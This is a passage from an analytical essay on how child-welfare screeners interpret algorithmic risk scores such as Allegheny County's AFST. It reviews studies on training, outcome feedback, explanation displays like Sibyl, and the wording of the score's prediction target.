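A nonprofit worker in the HAA study wanted the people who run that tool to have extensive training in "how to weigh the scores versus their intuitions". This is a different skill from knowing what a score predicts. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "critical use" for weighing an AI prediction against information that the person has and the model lacks. A screener makes critical use of the AFST when she considers a high score alongside the caller's account of what happened, which the model can't read.

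*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes judging people's reliance on AI by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. Under the common definition, people rely on AI appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. The paper argues that this rewards luck. Suppose two loan applicants look identical and the AI gives the same advice about both, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the advice both times would have relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the applicants apart.

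That is fairer to the loan officer, but it still requires agreement about what counts as doing better. The AFST may well forecast removal better than a screener can, but it isn't necessarily better at identifying whether a child is in danger now. Critical use avoids this problem because it is judged by how people reach a decision, not by whether each decision matches a recorded outcome.

Kawakami and colleagues ran a randomized online experiment on child maltreatment screening to test whether people can learn to use AI predictions critically. Novices practiced making screening decisions with an AI prediction. Their mistakes harmed nobody, and they could see many cases quickly, whereas a new screener has to wait for calls. Each case included a written narrative that the AI had not seen, and participants also explained their decisions.

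With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations show that they used the narratives to learn when to rely on the prediction. This is encouraging for a county that wants new screeners to avoid following a score blindly. It also suggests that practice could replace some of the months screeners now spend teaching themselves by guessing scores and rerunning referrals.

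But matching experienced workers' decisions doesn't show that novices understand what the score predicts, since some experienced workers may misread it themselves. Suppose a veteran often closes high-scoring referrals with mild allegations because she thinks the score is meant to measure present danger and has overestimated it. A novice who learns to close the same referrals would match her decisions and might share her mistake. The main results concern disagreement and the reasons for it, so they don't show whether the novices knew which event the AI was predicting. The participants also weren't working staff, so the results can't show whether practice would change beliefs that a screener has held for five years.

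### How feedback can teach the wrong thing

During practice, trainers could also tell trainees what happened to each child. This feedback works well when the outcome is what the trainee needs to judge. In three experiments, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told people how accurate an algorithm was and gave them feedback and training that let them assess their own skill. Being able to compare their skill with the algorithm's accuracy encouraged people to rely on the algorithm selectively. This comparison makes sense if the person's judgment and the algorithm's output address the same question.

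In child welfare they often aren't, and the easiest outcome to use as feedback is placement. Suppose a trainee estimates the chance, q, that a child is being harmed, and the training software marks her estimate against R, which is 1 if the child later entered care and 0 if not. Her average error is

E[(q − R)²],

which is smallest when q equals the chance of placement, given everything she can see about the case. The more she learns from the feedback, the closer her estimates come to a forecast of placement, even if she still calls them estimates of harm.

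The second of the two invented families described earlier has a 30 percent chance of harm and a 6.7 percent chance of removal. If a trainee correctly put the chance of harm at 30 percent, feedback based on removals would teach her over many such cases that her estimate was far too high. Lowering it to 6.7 percent would cut her average squared error by almost half, from about 0.117 to 0.063, and the software would report that she had improved. The same process would lead her to estimate about 16 percent for the first family. She would then think the first family's children were in more danger than the second's, when the danger is the same.

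She would also find the AFST much more convincing after this training, because her own judgments would now agree with it. A county could easily mistake that agreement for better understanding.

Using AI to teach carries a similar risk. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), which studies novices learning to diagnose lung cancer, distinguishes AI help during training from AI help with a new case. Help during training shapes the learner's first understanding of the task. Further tests can confirm whether a patient has cancer, so a novice who learns from an accurate cancer model learns something true about cancer. But a new screener who learned from a placement model would form her first idea of a dangerous home from records of cases in which courts had removed children from their families.

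Feedback could still be useful if trainers told staff plainly that they are practicing a forecast of removal and asked them to judge immediate safety separately. Allegheny already asks its screeners to rate risk and safety separately, so its trainers could check each rating against a different outcome. Checking the safety rating would require something like an investigator's findings from the first few days, which the county doesn't have for referrals it closed.

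### Explaining a score with comic strips

Kuo and colleagues gave people the most direct explanation of what a score predicts. They used eight comic strips, each covering one stage of HAA's design, including one on the events that HAA predicts. The county confirmed that the strips were accurate. Participants suggested their own ideas before seeing what the developers had chosen.

Asking for ideas first has an advantage over a lecture because participants who have just thought about how to measure harm to homeless people are ready to question the events the developers chose, as several did.

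Some also said they had learned a lot. A medical outreach provider had known about HAA only "in general terms" and had not seen the process laid out. Another nonprofit worker left "with a much better understanding" of it. The county worker who now felt able to be more open with applicants had been running HAA as part of the job. An applicant said she understood the application process better.

These comments are weak evidence that the strips corrected a misreading. Three of the four people didn't run HAA, and all four spoke in general terms, without saying what they had previously thought the score predicted. The researchers hadn't set out to test learning. They used the blank panels to ask how HAA ought to work, so the answers don't show how participants thought it did work. The study also had no comparison group and no later check on what people remembered. Participants who had just spent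 nearly two hours with a friendly researcher may have been inclined to say the time was useful.

Using the method for routine training would also take a lot of staff time, because the sessions were long and one-on-one. But only one or two of the eight strips dealt with what the score predicts, and a supervisor could go through those with a new employee in 15 minutes.

### Sibyl and the difference between inputs and targets

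Software could explain each score as it appears, which would take less staff time. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, which the researchers designed with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. The county was introducing a 1 to 20 score that forecast a child's removal from home within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of that score, was one of the researchers.

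Sibyl's designers first observed screeners working without the score, and later watched three teams use it on seven to nine old referrals each. One team said afterward that it knew too little about the score's meaning to use it accurately. The designers listed four problems to solve, which were lack of trust, disagreements with the model, ethical concerns and an unclear prediction target. Sibyl is therefore the only one of these displays designed partly to clarify that target.

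They considered a fifth problem, a target that is clear but unhelpful for the decision, and ruled it out because the developers had built the model specifically to provide relevant information. The developers' intention doesn't show that screeners found a two-year forecast of removal relevant, and many of the Allegheny workers did not.

The team designed five displays:

- Case-Specific Details listed the facts about a family and showed how far each had raised or lowered the score.
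- Sandbox let workers change up to four facts and see the new score.
- Similar Cases showed what had happened to children with similar records.
- Factor Importance ranked the facts that mattered most to the model in general.
- Factor Distributions showed the records of children who had received a given score, and the percentage of them whom the authorities had removed from home.

The researchers expected the first, fourth and fifth of these to clarify the target. For Case-Specific Details and Factor Importance, their reasoning was that a list of facts would make the score more concrete. But a list of facts describes inputs. Case-Specific Details uses a method called SHAP, which splits a prediction into an average and a contribution from each fact:

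prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Suppose the average referral has a 10 percent chance of removal. In one referral, the child is an infant, which adds five percentage points, and has only two earlier referrals, which subtracts two, so the total is 13 percent. A worker could read every line of this sum correctly and still believe that the total was the chance of abuse, because the list of contributions doesn't show which outcome is being predicted.

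The labels could even encourage that belief. Screeners in the county used "risk factors" and "protective factors" for things that make abuse more or less likely. The designers adopted the same words for facts that raise or lower the forecast of removal, because they wanted the display to match screeners' own language. One participant objected that two parents' missing birth dates appeared as a large bar on the protective side, "which I can't imagine is protective". As a claim about a child's safety, it is absurd. As a claim about a forecast of removal it could be right, perhaps because the software finds fewer records for a parent whose birth date is missing. (The facts in this test were synthetic, so the bar may also have been an accident of the data.)

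Only Factor Distributions directly shows how often the predicted event happened. A worker can look up a score of 20 and see what percentage of children with that score were removed from home. Similar Cases would also have shown removals, but screeners worried that it would bias decisions, and the researchers left it out of the formal tests.

They tested the rest first with 12 data and social scientists and then with 13 working screeners. After a short video about Sibyl, each participant reviewed up to seven cases with real but disguised descriptions of the allegations. In 73 case reviews, the screeners marked Case-Specific Details as helpful 67 times, Factor Distributions 15 times, Sandbox 12 times and Factor Importance never.

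Screeners strongly preferred explanations of the score's inputs. That makes sense for someone trying to work out why a particular family scored high, but it is weak evidence of which display best explains what the score predicts. A worker needs to see what a score of 20 means only once or twice, so even a good explanation of that might seem unhelpful by the fifth case. Screeners suggested that Factor Distributions could be useful in training.

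The questionnaire covered the screening decision, confidence, trust, the score's influence and how helpful the displays were, but not what the score predicts, either before or after participants used Sibyl. Screeners most often said that the score's agreement with their intuition had affected their trust. One trusted a score less because there was "no proof child is at any risk of abuse". That remark is as ambiguous as the ones from Allegheny and Douglas counties, even though this screener had the explanations on the screen.

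Zytek and colleagues are open about these limits. They measured how usable the displays seemed and left their effect on decisions for later work.

### What AFST staff made of new displays

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten ideas for changing the AFST, seven of them with sketches, with 12 Allegheny County screeners and supervisors. Nobody used a working version, so the study shows only what staff thought they wanted.

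Participants mostly wanted information about the model's inputs and some control over them. All eight people who discussed a way to add facts to the calculation or remove them thought it would help. Six of eight liked a list of the facts that the model had and hadn't considered. Listing the facts it hadn't considered could help with misreadings. A worker who saw that the model had no information about a visiting relative would have a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety. But workers still wouldn't learn from the list that the score predicted removal.

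One of the ten ideas concerned what the AFST predicts. The researchers asked five workers whether, in their experience, the tool might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one they were assessing themselves, and all five agreed. The idea was a discussion prompt with no sketch, and the question practically supplied the answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

One screener, C7, said that staff ask whether a child will be harmed, especially in the immediate future, rather than "will this child be removed". C7 clearly knew that the score predicts removal. Another screener, C9, agreed that the tool predicts something different from what staff assess, but thought it predicted "system involvement", which the researchers took to mean a family's use of public services. C9 objected that a parent who gets mental health care may be doing exactly the right thing.

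C9 is one of the few working screeners whom researchers have recorded naming the wrong event as the one the score predicts. A label reading only "this score does not measure immediate danger" might not be enough to prevent such mistakes, because C9 already believed that and was still wrong about what the score does measure. Allegheny's web page once described the score as predicting "future involvement in child welfare", which is close to C9's version, though there is no evidence that C9 had read it.

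In the same passage, Kawakami and colleagues themselves mistakenly describe the AFST as assessing the longer-term risk of child maltreatment, though elsewhere in the paper they correctly say that it predicts placement within two years. If researchers who study the tool closely can confuse the two, a short correction in a training session is unlikely to stop workers from doing so permanently.

### Percentages, curves and colors

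Perhaps the simplest interface change is to show the placement rate beside the score, and Douglas County did this from the start. Its screen had a dial with the score on one side and, in the middle, a chart of the placement rate at every score. Eiermann and colleagues point out that caseworkers could have agreed on a rate that would justify an investigation and treated any score with a higher rate as a reason to open one. In the recorded meetings, no team did this or even mentioned the percentages.

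The county had given staff the percentages without any way to use them in a yes-or-no decision, and the single large number on the dial was easier to talk about. An agency that adds percentages to its screen will probably get the same result unless it also explains how a 5 or 35 percent chance of placement should affect a decision.

More elaborate displays of probability can create new mistakes. One of the AFST sketches placed a bell-shaped curve over the score to show the forecast's uncertainty. One screener, C1, guessed that a family would fall toward the lower end if investigators had dismissed past reports, and toward the upper end if they had confirmed them. That is a reasonable way to think about evidence, but it is not what the curve showed. Another screener expected to be "even more confused" by the curve, and two supervisors said they would ignore it and read off the peak.

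The experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues with court professionals was a better test because it compared decisions made with a single probability to decisions made with a range. They found no difference, but they varied only the precision of the number, so the experiment couldn't show whether a clearer description of the predicted event would help.

Color can affect decisions more than numbers do. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, changing a label from orange to red may have led teams to open more investigations of families with almost the same forecast. A county that judged a new display by its effect on decisions could count the increase as a success, even if staff understood the score no better.

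The other two recent field trials, one by Grimon and Mills and one in Northampton County, randomized whether teams could see a score. Neither compared two descriptions of the same score, so they also don't show whether wording matters.

Allegheny's screen could describe the forecast better by replacing the words "high-risk protocol" with a sentence such as "After an investigation, a child entered care within two years in about 48 of 100 past referrals with this label." The figure comes from the 2018 model's test records, so the county would need to update it. This wording includes the event, the time window and the decision that the forecast assumes. It gives a frequency instead of a rank, and it refers to the whole referral, which avoids the question of which sibling produced the score. Nobody has tested whether screeners would read it correctly or keep reading it after the first month.

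### Changing the target instead of the worker

Even a perfect label would not help C7, who knows that the score predicts removal and thinks that is the wrong thing to predict. Zytek and colleagues list a different remedy for an unhelpful target, retraining the model to predict something else. The health care example shows that this can change which patients a score ranks first, and the list there could have improved without any new training for staff.

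Kawakami and colleagues recommend that developers choose targets together with the people who will use them. If an agency wants a target that changes how staff decide, as Allegheny does, they suggest that it work out with staff where existing decisions go wrong and how a forecast could help. Agreeing on this might help more than a clearer screen, because workers would know both that the score is a two-year forecast and why.

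One supervisor in their study said that, over a long period, a child may enter care for reasons no screener could foresee, such as the death of a single mother. The supervisor therefore wanted the county to judge screening decisions only by referrals and placements in the first 90 days. The supervisor proposed this to measure staff performance, but developers could use the same window as a prediction target, which would be much closer to the question screeners say they are asking.

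Shortening the window to 90 days, however, would make the score depend even more on the agency's own decisions, because an investigation can lead to removal most directly in the weeks after it opens. The score would also miss families whose problems build slowly, and Allegheny introduced the tool partly to find those families.

Another possibility is to forecast how much a family would benefit. Coston and colleagues distinguish tools that look for the riskiest cases from tools that look for the cases most responsive to help. They note that child welfare agencies have to respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in present or impending danger, so standard practice is to look for the riskiest. With Y(0) and Y(1) as the outcomes without and with an investigation, a measure of benefit would be

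E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X].

This works if Y is harm. If Y is placement, the estimated benefit will often be negative because investigations lead to removals. Ranking families by that estimate would place those where an investigator would find serious danger near the bottom. Developers who want to predict benefit therefore can't reuse the placement records and would need a better measure of harm than anyone now has.

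Staff can also misunderstand a new target. Some Allegheny workers never learned that the 2018 model had started using the current allegations. Screeners who have spent years learning what kinds of cases score a 19 would probably apply their old beliefs to the new score unless someone explained the change.

### Would a clearer label make staff ignore the score?

A county might hesitate to make the target clearer because some workers who understand it, such as C7, think it is the wrong target. The nonprofit worker who understood HAA much better after the comic strips said that its validity "causes me great concern". If a vague word like "risk" makes screeners take a high score more seriously, a precise label could lead them to close referrals that deserve a visit.

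Dismissing the forecast could do serious harm. Using California investigations from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculated that most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those earlier reports probably described nothing alarming. A screener who looks only for immediate danger will close reports like these, and a forecast based on a family's history is one of the few things that might change her mind. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' first stated aim for the AFST is to miss fewer conditions that may contribute to future maltreatment.

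The objection has merit, but it assumes that the extra investigations a vague label produces are the right ones. A screener who thinks a score of 19 means the child is in danger now will send an investigator to look for that danger. If the investigator finds food in the refrigerator and an apparently healthy child, the agency may close the case and conclude the score was wrong, even though the family needed help with a problem that would take months to become dangerous. Staff who see this happen often enough may stop trusting high scores.

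There is also some evidence that workers can use a score well while holding a modest view of what it tells them. Supervisors in the Colorado trial thought their tool only summarized a family's history, yet children had fewer hospital admissions for injuries when teams could see the score. Nobody knows whether describing the tool as more powerful would have improved or worsened the results.

The county tried to keep both the precision and the urgency in its own 2024 wording, which refers to safety problems so serious that a judge will order a child's removal within two years. But this wording could also suggest that the problems already exist, the misreading that a clearer label is supposed to prevent.

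A precise label might also affect referrals with low scores. The department's second aim is to reduce intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely, and its low-risk protocol recommends closing some referrals for that reason. But a low score means only that removal is unlikely. A screener who understood this might investigate more of these families to be safe. That would help children whose danger doesn't show up in the records, but it would also put other families through unnecessary investigations.
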